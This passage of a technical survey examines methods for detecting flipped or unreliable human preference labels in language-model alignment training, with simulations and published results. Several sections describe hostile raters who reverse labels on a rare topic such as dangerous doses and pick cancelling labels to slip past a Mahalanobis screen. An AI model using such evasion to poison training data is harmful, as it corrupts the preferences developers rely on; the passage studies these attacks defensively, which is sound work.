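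The controlled tests in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* were close to that ideal. The film-review test used deterministic labels from a sentiment classifier and excluded pairs with close scores. With 40% of the labels flipped, 93% of those flagged had in fact been flipped. Detection was almost perfect on HH Golden, a version of Anthropic's HH in which the preferred responses come from GPT-4, but this dataset is unusually easy. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a one-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels ranked 99% of test pairs correctly on HH Golden but only 68% on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses.

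The estimate of the noise rate has a closed form, which simplifies to

$$\hat\epsilon = 1 - \frac{\overline{q}\;\overline{q^{\gamma}}}{\overline{q^{1+\gamma}}},$$

where the bars are averages over the dataset. If the model is very confident, every q is near 0 or 1, and the formula gives the share of labels that the model contradicts. That equals the flip rate if honest raters never pick the worse response. If they sometimes do, the formula counts their choices as noise. Take a clean dataset in which every margin is 2. Even the true reward gives an estimate of 10%, and a fully confident model gives 12%.

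The estimator gave about 25% on the original Anthropic HH, the highest of three datasets without injected flips. A confident model would produce the same figure if every label were honest and raters split 75:25 on each comparison. The estimate also depends on γ. On the film reviews with 40% flips, it was 24% at γ = 2 and 44% at γ = 8.

Bukharin and colleagues found non-zero shifts for only 1.2% of the HH dialogues and 10.8% of comparisons in a dataset of summaries. A smaller penalty λ in R3M produces more non-zero shifts. The optimal-transport method mentioned earlier gave 39% for HH, so published figures for the noise in that dataset range from about 1% to 39%, a spread that reflects the methods more than the raters.

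On inspection, many of the labels that Hölder-DPO flagged in HH belonged to prompts that a model ought to refuse, with two responses that both gave the harmful information. A label on such a pair is unreliable, but reversing it wouldn't make it right. Removing the flagged pairs raised the win rate of every method tested, as judged by GPT-4, and ordinary DPO trained on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data. This is a good practical reason to remove the pairs, but it doesn't show how many of their labels were wrong, because removing pairs in which neither response is acceptable could help just as much.

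### A weight that can reverse a label

In October 2026, Luo and colleagues introduced reliability-weighted DPO, or RW-DPO. Each comparison gets an unknown weight w between 0 and 1, and the recorded label has probability

$$w\,q + (1-w)(1-q).$$

When a comparison's weight w is 1, the method uses the ordinary likelihood. At one half the label has no effect on the fit, and at 0 the method treats it as reversed. If the weights were unconstrained, the method could discount or reverse any label, so it adds a penalty for each departure from 1. The penalty rises with −log w and then levels off, so it stays finite at w = 0 and complete reversal remains possible.

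Training alternates between two steps:

1. Starting from an ordinary DPO fit, the program divides every margin by a robust measure of the margins' spread and updates the weights. Labels that the reward supports, or contradicts only mildly, keep a weight of exactly 1.
2. It refits the policy with the new weights.

In the configuration Luo and colleagues recommend for recovering flipped labels, a label keeps its full weight until the reward contradicts it by one robust standard deviation. The label loses weight between 1 and 1.87 standard deviations, and beyond 1.87 repeated updates reverse it completely.

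The starting point matters because reversing every label and replacing every w with 1 − w leaves the likelihood unchanged. The penalty favours the solution that treats most labels as correct, but the alternating steps only improve on the fit they start from. Luo and colleagues describe a case where this fails even though only a minority of labels are wrong. In their example, feature space contains a second, wrong direction, and the flipped labels are exactly those for comparisons where the wrong and true directions disagree. Clear-cut labels then match the wrong direction everywhere, so ordinary DPO moves towards it and RW-DPO stays nearby. Raters who always favour the more flattering answer, for example, could produce this pattern.

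Luo and colleagues prove that, from a good starting point and with a constant share of flipped labels, RW-DPO finds the right direction and nearly all the flips as the dataset grows. The proof assumes that the margins also grow, faster than log n, so that close comparisons become rare. This assumption avoids the limit for one label, but collecting more data doesn't make raters more decided about two responses. The main theorems also don't cover the settings used in the experiments, although a further result covers the configuration for recovering flips.

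### How well the flags work in simulation

Luo and colleagues tested RW-DPO in the same simulations as trimmed likelihood. The table below covers the clear-cut design, in which 5% or 10% of all labels were flipped, all where the margin was at least 3.5. The "penalised shift" in the table is the linear version of the idea behind R3M.

| Method | Flips flagged | Clean labels flagged | Flags that are flips |
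|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed fit | 94% | 0.4% | 95% |
| Penalised shift | 99% | 35% | 19% |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15% | 35% |
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |

A precision of 91% is consistent with the limit for one label. With a standard deviation of 4, about 38% of the margins are 3.5 or more, so if only those labels are flipped, flipping 10% of all labels means flipping 26% of them. By the formula for the odds, a label that contradicts a margin of 3.5 is then wrong with a probability of 92%. When flips could occur at margins as low as 1.5, RW-DPO flagged 70% of the flips with a precision of 83%.

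Trimming did about as well as RW-DPO on clear-cut flips, but RW-DPO did little harm when no labels were flipped. Its relative error was then 0.178, close to the 0.162 of ordinary training, whereas trimming more than quadrupled the error.

A reward distorted by wrong labels is a poor tool for finding them. In the hardest simulations, the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, and the features had a skewed distribution. Over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the fitted weights pointed 34° away from the true ones with ordinary training and 32° away with RW-DPO, compared with 9° for a fit to the clean labels. At 40% flips, both methods were off by more than 58°.

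### Language models: better policies, mediocre detection

Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, with 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped at random. They compared RW-DPO with several alternatives, including PLC-DPO (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026). For each label, PLC-DPO computes scores for whether it is clean, flipped or a tie, and uses these scores to mix the ordinary loss, the loss of the reversed label and a loss that discourages large margins. The win rates below are against ordinary DPO trained on the unflipped labels. A separate reward model judged the responses to 2,000 prompts, and each figure is an average over three runs.

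| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO, given the true flip rate | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Correcting for the known flip rate recovered only part of the lost performance, and cDPO reduced performance further, as its effect on the margins would suggest. With RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, even flipping 30% of the labels caused no visible drop in performance. A model trained on badly corrupted labels outperformed one trained on the original labels.

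These two methods missed most of the flips. RW-DPO flagged 30–31% of the flips at each rate, along with 11–13% of the other labels. Its precision was 24% at 10% flips, 40% at 20% and 50% at 30%. At 10%, about 610 of its roughly 2,540 flags were on flips, and it missed nearly 1,400 others. Luo and colleagues had chosen a cautious setting in which no weight could fall below 0.54, so the method never reversed a label and only reduced the effect of suspicious ones to almost nothing.

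PLC-DPO's corrections targeted flipped labels no better than chance. Luo and colleagues measured the share of each method's total correction that fell on flipped labels. It was 10%, 20% and 30% for PLC-DPO, exactly the flip rates, and 26%, 43% and 51% for RW-DPO. Despite this difference, the two methods had nearly the same win rates.

PLC-DPO's inaccuracy in identifying flipped labels may come from how it standardises the margins. It subtracts their running average before dividing by their spread, so a positive but below-average margin counts as evidence of a flip, even though a positive margin means the model ranks the two responses as the label does. In one of Cho and colleagues' own tests, on a 7-billion-parameter model with 5% of labels flipped, "flipped" was the most probable state for 26% of the comparisons.

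Cho and colleagues report conflicting figures for how well their flip scores detect flipped labels. They use the AUROC, the probability that a random flipped label gets a higher flip score than a random unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5. In their "hard-pair corruption" test, the AUROC rose from 0.29 at 5% flips to 0.49 at 20% and 0.59 at 30%. Elsewhere in the paper, it is 0.73 at 20% flips. They warn that the scores determine how training treats a comparison and aren't an audit of the labels, which seems the right way to read them.

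These precision figures are somewhat too low because UltraFeedback has its own label errors. Cho and colleagues found that an independent reward model disagreed with 23% of the labels in a held-out sample, and that PLC-DPO's flip score predicted these disagreements fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78. Some flags on labels assumed to be clean may therefore be correct. But two models can share a bias that the original labels don't have, so their agreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong.

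### Why a better policy is weak evidence of detection

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO had higher win rates than ordinary DPO even without injected flips. At 30% flips, however, they ranked only 61% of the clean test pairs correctly, against 65% for DPO and 67% for cDPO, which had the lowest win rate of all. If the higher win rates came from learning the true preferences behind the wrong labels, one would expect accuracy on clean labels to rise too.

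These methods may do better because they move the policy further, not because they detect wrong labels. Raters sometimes honestly choose the worse response, and those choices keep the fitted margins moderate. Discounting or reversing them inflates the margins, just as trimming 10% of clean labels raised a weight from 2 to 3.8 in the earlier example. In DPO, larger margins mean that the policy has moved further from its starting point, and moving further still improved results in this experiment. After one pass through the data, ordinary DPO on clean labels won only 38% of the time against its own result after two. A method that moves the policy further in the same number of passes would therefore beat the baseline whichever labels it corrected.

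Cho and colleagues' experiments without injected flips only partly fit this account. Averaged over four benchmarks, the full method won 59.0% of comparisons with ordinary DPO. Removing its ability to reverse labels lowered that to 51.6%, so reversal helped. But a variant that only rescaled the margins won 51.2%, which suggests that rescaling alone isn't enough. Some of the reversals may have corrected natural errors, but the win rates don't show how many.

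The same caution applies to older results. When Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on HH, R3M raised the win rate over the starting model from 60% to 64%, with Claude 3 as the judge. Claude 3 also agreed less often with the labels to which R3M had assigned a shift than with the rest. This is better evidence than the win rate that R3M detects wrong labels, although it still measures agreement between models.

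In their robot simulations, where the true reward is available, they flipped the labels of the comparisons with the largest reward differences, where a wrong label should be easiest to detect. On a running robot with 12.5% of labels flipped, ordinary training reached 84% of the return achieved with the true reward, and R3M reached 87%. With 25% flipped, the figures fell to 9% and 21%. Such errors are easy to detect with an accurate reward, but they also do the most damage to the fitted reward that would be used to detect them.

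### Pooling evidence across comparisons

The probability that a contradicting label is wrong depends on its margin and on the flip rate, which can vary between labels. Suppose the flip rate is 40% for pairs of long responses and 2% for pairs of short ones. At a margin of 2, a contradicting label then has an 83% chance of being wrong on a long pair and a 13% chance on a short pair.

Xu and colleagues use this in flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO). They keep Copas's likelihood but let the flip rate ε vary, predicting it by logistic regression from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable the text is to the model, and the model's margin. Training alternates between the flip model and the policy. If the predicted flip rate exceeds one half, the method reverses the label's effect on training.

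In tests on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, the one-billion-parameter model ranked 71% of clean test pairs correctly with FA-DPO and 52% with ordinary DPO. On HH Golden the figures were 99% and 59%. The test suited FA-DPO because a logistic model of the same general kind as the fitted one had generated the flips. The predicted flip probabilities correlated at 0.94 with the true ones, even though the fitted model used only length.

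To use the flip model with real raters, we would have to guess which features of a comparison lead to mistakes and separate mistakes from preferences. If 70% of the labels on one subject contradict the predictions of a reward fitted to other subjects, raters may be getting that subject wrong, or they may want something different there.

The rater's identity is often a more direct clue to a label's reliability than the length of the responses. Luo and colleagues point out that their likelihood becomes an older model, Crowd-BT, when it uses one weight per rater instead of one per comparison. Each rater's weight then depends on all of their labels, so many weak contradictions can add up to strong evidence.

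## How many labels must a rater give before a bad one stands out?

To weigh a rater's labels together, we need a single point that summarises them. Add up the signed vectors yx of the rater's m comparisons and divide by √m:

$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{j=1}^{m} y_j x_j.$$

From here on, m is the number of labels a rater gives, not the margin. If a rater's four signed vectors are (1, −2), (1, 1), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), they add up to (1, −2), and the rater vector s is half that, (0.5, −1).

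Suppose each rater gets random comparisons from the same pool and labels them independently, without copying other raters or asking a chatbot. An honest rater's signed vectors then have a mean μ, which points towards higher reward, and a covariance matrix Σ. By the central limit theorem, the rater vector s is approximately Gaussian with mean √m·μ and covariance Σ when m is reasonably large, even if the distribution of single comparisons is lopsided. Gaussian distributions are elliptical, so a robust elliptical estimator suits rater vectors much better than single comparisons.

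The estimator still has to estimate the centre, as the MCD does. If the centre were fixed at zero, reversing all of a rater's labels would leave the rater's distance unchanged, just as reversing the label on a single comparison leaves that comparison's distance unchanged. A random rater's vector lies near zero, so it would also look more ordinary than an honest rater's.

Unequal workloads can also make honest raters look like outliers. Dividing by √m gives every honest rater the same covariance, but the mean, √m·μ, grows with m. An honest rater with 200 labels is therefore centred as far from the honest raters with 50 labels as a coin-flipper with 50 labels is. Subtracting √m times an estimate of μ from each rater's vector corrects for this.

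Survey researchers already use this kind of distance to find people who fill in questionnaires without reading them. *Careless responding detection revisited* describes the Mahalanobis distance as very effective in earlier experiments and simulations, but a table in *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting* lists it as effective only for truly random responses. Ticking the same box throughout isn't random in that sense. In preference data, however, a rater who always picks the response on the left gives random labels if the interface shuffles the positions.

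### The separation formula

Let δ² = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, the squared length of the mean signed vector μ in units of the covariance Σ. For an honest rater, the squared Mahalanobis distance of s from the centre √m·μ follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, where p is the number of features, so its average is p.

A reversed rater opposes the shared preference as reliably as an honest rater follows it. This rater's vector has mean −√m·μ, which is 2√m·μ away from the centre, and that adds

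$$(2\sqrt{m}\,\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (2\sqrt{m}\,\mu) = 4m\delta^2$$

to the average squared distance. Statisticians call this added amount the noncentrality. A random rater's vector has mean zero, which is only √m·μ away from the centre, so the noncentrality is mδ². A random rater therefore needs about four times as many labels as a reversed one to stand out equally.

Suppose there are ten features, whitened so that the average of xxᵀ is the identity matrix, and μ has length 0.4. Then Σ = I − μμᵀ, and δ² = 0.16/0.84 = 0.19. Suppose also that we know the centre and the covariance exactly, and that we flag any rater whose squared distance exceeds 23.2, which an honest rater has a 1% chance of doing.

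| Labels per rater | Noncentrality, reversed | Noncentrality, random | Reversed raters flagged | Random raters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 20% | 4% |
| 50 | 38 | 9.5 | 98.5% | 30% |
| 200 | 152 | 38 | nearly 100% | 98% |

(The Gaussian approximation is crude for a single label, so the first row means only that the test is barely better than its false-alarm rate. The last column also allows for the slightly wider spread of random raters' vectors along μ.)

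The test needs about 35 labels per rater to flag nine out of ten reversed raters, and nearly 150 to flag the same share of random ones. With 19 labels, the median in PRISM, it would flag about half of the reversed raters and fewer than a tenth of the random ones, and with 2.7, the average in Chatbot Arena, it would be useless.

These figures depend heavily on how clear the comparisons are. If the features are Gaussian and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, a mean μ of length 0.4 corresponds to margins with a standard deviation of about 0.95, and two honest raters would agree only 58% of the time. If they agreed 81% of the time, as in the better datasets, μ would have length 0.72 and δ² would be 1.1. The same separation would then take about a sixth as many labels.

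Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, many of the raters the test flags can be honest. If 1,000 raters give 50 labels each and 50 of those raters label at random, the test flags about 15 of the random raters and nine or ten honest ones. Dismissing everyone flagged would therefore be a mistake about two times in five.

These two kinds of rater are also easier to detect if we know the direction of μ. We can then measure each rater's position along it and ignore the other nine dimensions. This scores how well the rater agrees with the shared preference, with more credit for clear comparisons. At 50 labels and the same false-alarm rate, this score flags 76% of random raters, compared with 30% for the elliptical distance. But it misses a rater who deviates in some other direction, for example by following the shared preference while also rewarding flattery that the crowd doesn't care about. The elliptical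 distance can detect any such deviation, but because it covers every direction, it has less power against each one.

### Raters who guess some of the time

Few careless raters guess on every comparison. A rater who answers a share a of them carefully and guesses on the rest has a mean vector of a√m·μ, so the noncentrality is (1 − a)²mδ². Detecting a rater who guesses 40% of the time takes 6.25 times as many labels as detecting one who always guesses, or about 900 in the example. Detecting one who guesses 20% of the time takes about 3,500.

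Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, ask how many labels an expert would have to inspect to detect the same kind of rater. They prove a lower bound on the error of any test, even one that knows the true preference probability of every comparison. On three preference datasets, the expert must inspect 100 to 500 labels per rater before the bound falls to a reasonable level. On a fourth, where most preferences are clear, far fewer are enough. They conclude that checking a few hundred labels per rater every week is infeasible, since experts with that much time could do the labelling themselves.

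An alternative is to show raters some comparisons twice and count how often they repeat their choice. A guesser repeats it half the time. An attentive rater should repeat it much more often, even on a question that divides the crowd, so close calls are less of a problem for this test. How much it helps depends on how consistent attentive people are, and ten people who re-judged answers to their own ChatGPT queries made the same choice only 68% of the time. The test also can't identify a rater whose labels are reversed, because that rater may be perfectly consistent.

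### Raters who escape

A more worrying case is a rater who labels honestly except on one topic, where they reverse every label. Suppose the topic makes up a share f of the comparisons. Only those labels change, so the rater's mean vector shifts by 2f√m times the topic's own mean signed vector. If that vector has the same length as μ in units of Σ, the noncentrality is 4f²mδ². For a topic with 3% of the comparisons, f² is 0.0009, and the rater would need about 39,000 labels to stand out as clearly as a fully reversed rater does with 35.

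Far fewer labels are needed if the topic has its own feature. If the feature "states a dangerous dose" differs between the two responses in 3% of comparisons, and honest raters choose the safe answer 90% of the time, the feature's signed value has a mean of 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.024 and a variance of about 0.029. Reversing the dose labels moves the mean by 0.048, which adds 0.048²/0.029 = 0.078 to the squared distance per label, a tenth of what a fully reversed rater adds. About 350 labels would then be enough, because the Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions in which honest raters vary little.

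Only about ten of those 350 labels are on doses. A rater who gives 50 labels sees one or two dose comparisons on average, and about a fifth of such raters see none. A developer who fears sabotage on a rare topic has to give each rater enough comparisons on that topic, whatever the features.

Raters who know the features can also deliberately avoid detection. In the example with 50 labels, an honest rater's squared distance averages 10, mostly from noise. A hostile rater could choose labels that cancel, making s exactly zero. The squared distance is then mδ² = 9.5, slightly below the honest average, even though the labels don't reflect the shared preference at all. A coin-flipper is easier to detect because random noise adds to that 9.5.

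Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, prove that other scoring methods share this weakness with the Mahalanobis distance. They consider every method that gives each data source a score, discards the sources with the highest scores and averages the rest. When there are at least as many features as sources, some contamination always leaves such a method with a larger error than the theoretical minimum, and the excess grows with the number of features. They instead filter on the combined pattern of the sources. Twenty raters who all deviate in the same direction produce too much variance in that direction, even if each of them looks ordinary.

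### What grouping does to an adversary

An adversary who stays below the cut-off has a limited effect. In the example, a rater who escapes the test can be at most √23.2 = 4.8 units from the centre. If 10% of raters are at that distance, directly opposite the shared preference, they move the average rater vector by 0.48 units, whatever the value of m. The honest mean vector has length √m·δ, which is 3.1 with 50 labels, 6.2 with 200 and 12.3 with 800. So the bad raters can weaken the average preference by 16% with 50 labels, 8% with 200 and 4% with 800. Without screening, if 10% of raters reversed their labels, they would weaken it by 20% however many labels they gave.

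As each rater gives more labels, a bad rater has to behave more like an honest one to avoid detection. The harm falls as ε/√m, where ε is the fraction of bad raters and m is the number of labels per rater.

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, showed that the same rate holds in general. Their motivating case was a phone keyboard that learns from millions of users which word people mean by a given typo, while some accounts try to sabotage it. Each user supplies a batch of m samples. A fraction ε of the users may send anything at all, and may look at the honest batches first. The others sample from distributions within η of a common one, so η measures honest variation between people. The best achievable error is of order

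$$\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

*Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2019) notes that with one sample per user, the error limit is of order ε. That limit left an 11-point range for the honest preference when 10% of labels were bad. If instead 10% of raters are bad and each rater judges 50 equally clear comparisons, the range shrinks to less than two points, provided that all honest raters share the same preference.

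### Why more raters don't remove the rest

Qiao and Valiant prove that the remaining error persists even with infinitely many sources (here, raters). If each rater gives 50 labels and honest raters pick A 72% of the time, their counts of A form a bell curve around 36. At 73.7%, the curve centers just under 37, and the two curves overlap by about 89%. An adversary controlling 10% of the raters can hide the difference by adding high counts when the true rate is 72% and low counts when it is 73.7%. The histogram over all raters then looks the same in both cases, so recruiting more raters doesn't help tell them apart.

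More labels per rater help because they narrow both curves. At 200 labels each, the curves for 72% and 73.7% overlap too little for 10% of the raters to account for the difference between them. Only preferences within about 0.9 points of each other remain indistinguishable.

Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026), in *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, make the trade-off explicit for the mean of a Gaussian. They apply Huber's mixture to whole sources, so that the average of each source's m samples follows

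$$(1-\epsilon)\,N(\theta, 1/m) + \epsilon\,G,$$

where θ is the mean to be estimated and G is arbitrary. Without privacy requirements, and up to logarithmic factors, the best possible squared error with K sources is the larger of

$$\frac{1}{mK} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\epsilon^2}{m}.$$

Only the first term shrinks as K grows, and the two are equal at K = 1/ε². If 10% of raters are bad, recruiting more than about 100 raters gains little. If 5% are bad, that threshold rises to about 400. Extra labels per rater reduce both terms. For a fixed total number of labels, this favors using a moderate number of raters who each give many labels over a very large number who each give few, at least when the raters share a single preference.

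When workloads differ, Ng and colleagues find that the most informative group of sources alone determines the best rate, again up to logarithmic factors. Suppose 1,000 raters give five labels each, 100 raters give 500 each, and 10% of both groups are bad. The contamination term is 0.002 for the occasional raters and 0.00002 for the busy ones, so ignoring the occasional raters loses little. But the theorem assumes that every source is bad with the same probability, and if the careless raters are also the fastest, the busiest group is the least reliable.

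### From distributions to preferences

*A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) extends the theory to classification and mentions users who deliberately bias their feedback as a motivating example. Its argument resembles the one about the cut-off. For any event, such as "the rater picks the longer response", honest raters' frequencies vary by about 1/√m around the true value. Bad raters whose frequencies are equally close can move the overall average only by about ε/√m, and bad raters whose frequencies are farther away stand out.

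The algorithm gives each rater a corruption score for each event. The score is zero if the rater's frequency is close enough to the median rater's, and otherwise it is the squared difference. Whenever the total score for some event is too high, the algorithm removes raters until it falls. A classifier fitted to the remaining data then has an error rate that exceeds the best possible one by at most the order of

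$$\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\epsilon)}{m}}.$$

With 10% bad raters, this error term is 15 percentage points at one label per rater and two points at 50, ignoring constant factors. A linear reward model counts as a classifier here if we consider only which of two responses it scores higher. The theorem therefore covers how often the model picks the wrong response, but not how far apart it scores the two responses.

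The guarantee is far from usable. The general algorithm can't be run in practice, and the efficient version handles only inputs that are a single number. Even with ten features, the theorem requires about 6,000 raters before constants, while MultiPref had 227. With the constants included, 10% bad raters and 50 labels each, "close enough to the median" means within 96 percentage points, so hardly anyone could get a positive score. With 1,000 labels each, it means within 21 points. Qiao and Valiant's own guarantee has a constant of 60 in front of ε/√m, so it improves on pooling all the labels only when each rater gives more than 3,600. A tighter proof would presumably lower these numbers, and later algorithms are much faster. For the original problem of learning a distribution, *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) targets ε√(log(1/ε)/m),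 which at ε = 10% is only 1.5 times the optimal rate.

All of these results need a majority of honest raters, but a developer with a small set of trusted labels can do without one. For each source (here, a rater), Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, search for the model whose average loss on that source's data differs most from its average loss on the trusted set. They then choose weights that favour sources with small differences, with a penalty for relying on too few samples. The method makes no assumption about how many sources are bad, but it needs plenty of data from each one. With only a handful of labels, the search will find a model with a large difference in loss even when the rater is honest.

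### Honest variation doesn't average out

The other term in the error, η, doesn't depend on m. For a question with two answers, Jain and Orlitsky give the lower bound as η + ε/(2√(2m)). Suppose honest raters' preferences differ from the common one by up to 5 percentage points, 10% of raters are bad, and each rater gives 50 labels. The bound is then 5.5 points, with 5 from honest variation and 0.5 from the bad raters.

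The same thing happens with many features. Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation with Untrusted Batches*, let every honest source have a mean of its own, up to √α away from the target. With N sources, m samples each and p features, the best possible error is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{p}{mN}} + \sqrt{\alpha}.$$

The first term is larger than ε/√m because the only assumption about the data is that their covariance is bounded, so the honest samples may have much heavier tails than a Gaussian. More labels per rater shrink the first two terms but don't change the third.

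These worst-case bounds allow for all the honest raters leaning the same way. If their tastes scatter evenly around the average, most of the variation cancels out in a large crowd, and the average preference is easier to estimate than the bounds suggest. The variation still interferes with detection. An honest rater whose own mean signed vector differs from μ by a fixed amount v has a noncentrality of m·vᵀΣ⁻¹v, which grows with m just as it does for a bad rater. With enough labels, the test therefore flags honest raters whose tastes differ from the average. If v is a quarter as long as μ in units of Σ, the rater looks ordinary at 50 labels, but at 2,400 labels stands out as much as a random rater does at 150.

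## How well do methods that estimate each rater's reliability work?

Most published methods for discounting bad raters describe each rater by one number or a small table of numbers, not a rater vector, and estimate it together with the preferences. The idea goes back to the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who in 1979 estimated the error rates of several observers without knowing the right answers. Their procedure estimates the answers from all the reports, scores each observer against those estimates, gives the better observers more weight in the next round, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

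### Two models of an unreliable rater

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, adapted the idea to comparisons. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives rater k a probability η of reporting the true preference. Writing Δ for the margin, the rater picks A with probability

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \eta_k\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-\Delta).$$

An honest rater has η = 1, a random one η = ½ and a reversed one η = 0. The likelihood is Copas's, with a separate flip rate, 1 − η, for each rater.

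The main alternative multiplies the margin by a signed number β:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma(\beta_k \Delta).$$

Here an honest rater has β = 1, a random one β = 0 and a reversed one β = −1. The two models agree on these three types but differ for raters in between. The table shows how often a mediocre rater picks the better response under each model.

| Margin | Honest rater | η = 0.8 | β = 0.5 |
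|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 | over 99% | 80% | 95% |

Distracted raters get even easy comparisons wrong at a constant rate, so a correctness probability suits them. A multiplier is better for attentive raters with poor judgement, who struggle only when the responses are close.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit the multipliers without any comparisons whose answers are known in advance. With the rewards held fixed, their update is

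$$\beta_k = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2},$$

where d is the estimated reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and κ is a factor that equals ¼ when β is zero. For a rater who picks the better response in five of eight comparisons with a margin of 1, the first update from zero gives β = 0.5, and later ones settle at 0.51. The algorithm then updates the rewards, and so on. Shejole and colleagues prove that the likelihood never falls and that the procedure converges, though not necessarily to the best solution. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* also gives each rater a quality parameter, in order to compare generative models from human judgements.

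### One update of RE-PO

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the correctness probability in language-model training. Let q be the probability the current model gives to the recorded label. Each round has three steps.

1. Compute the posterior probability w that the label is correct:

$$w = \frac{q\,\eta_k}{q\,\eta_k + (1-q)(1-\eta_k)}.$$

2. Refit the model, counting each label as recorded with weight w and as reversed with weight 1 − w:

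$$L = -\sum_i \big[w_i \log q_i + (1-w_i)\log(1-q_i)\big].$$

3. Set each rater's η to the average of w over that rater's labels.

Step 1 is easier to calculate with odds, because the odds that a label is correct are the odds of q times the odds of η. Suppose two raters judge the same four comparisons, disagree on all of them, and both start at η = 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1.

| Comparison | Rater 1: q | Rater 1: w | Rater 2: q | Rater 2: w |
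|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| New η | | 0.93 | | 0.74 |

In the refit, a label pushes its margin with a force of w − q, compared with 1 − q in ordinary training. Rater 2's label on comparison 1 therefore pushes with a force of 0.4 instead of 0.9. The force is zero when η is one half. When η is lower, the force changes direction, so the method treats the rater's labels as evidence for the opposite choice.

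If the model's probabilities stayed fixed, two more updates would take rater 2's reliability to 0.51 and then 0.33. Eventually it would reach 0 and rater 1's would reach 1, but four labels are too few to justify such certainty. For a rater with η = 0.9 and comparisons with a margin of 1, the standard error of η is about 0.23 with 19 labels and 0.07 with 184, even if the true reward is known.

Cao and colleagues prove that the updates converge to a rater's true reliability from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that already gives every comparison its true preference probability, but in practice the model learns from the same unreliable labels. An overconfident model also biases the reliability estimate, as it biases Hölder-DPO's estimate of the noise rate. If the model is fully confident, an honest rater working at a margin of 2 gets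 an estimated reliability of 0.88 instead of 1.

### What RE-PO's experiments measure

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against reference answers. The win rates below correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training data | Model | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback prompts, no rater identities | Mistral 7B | 28.5% | 35.5% |
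| UltraFeedback prompts, no rater identities | Llama 3 8B | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| MultiPref, 227 raters | Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiPref, 227 raters | Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |

The largest gain, seven points, can't come from telling raters apart, because the UltraFeedback-based datasets don't record who gave each label and Cao and colleagues treated all labels as the work of one virtual rater. With a single η, RE-PO is Copas's likelihood with an estimated flip rate. The gain also depends on the starting value of η. Starting at 0.75 or 0.99 instead of 0.9 reduced the win rate from 35.5% to about 31%, and Cao and colleagues compared these values on the same benchmark they used for the main result.

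MultiPref is a more relevant test because it includes rater identities. RE-PO's improvement on it also held up with a different judge. However, the reported comparison is with ordinary DPO, not with a version of RE-PO that treats all 227 raters as one. Since the single-rater version improved on DPO by similar amounts elsewhere, the MultiPref result doesn't show how much the rater identities contributed.

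Most of the estimated reliabilities in MultiPref were close to 1, with a tail of much lower values. A higher starting value moved the main peak closer to 1, although the starting value makes no difference in the theorem. The tail persisted in every setting, but a low value doesn't prove that a rater was careless. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) found that filters designed for tasks with a single right answer often remove people who simply disagree.

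A controlled test gives better evidence that RE-PO can measure reliability. Cao and colleagues took GPT-4o's labels as the truth, gave each simulated rater a copy of an UltraFeedback-based dataset, and added random errors. With one rater, the estimate closely followed the true reliability as the errors increased. With two raters, the estimate fell for the one whose errors increased and stayed steady for the other. But each simulated rater labelled a whole dataset, whereas the average MultiPref rater gave 184 labels. The errors were also random, as RE-PO's model assumes.

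### Estimating reliability from votes alone

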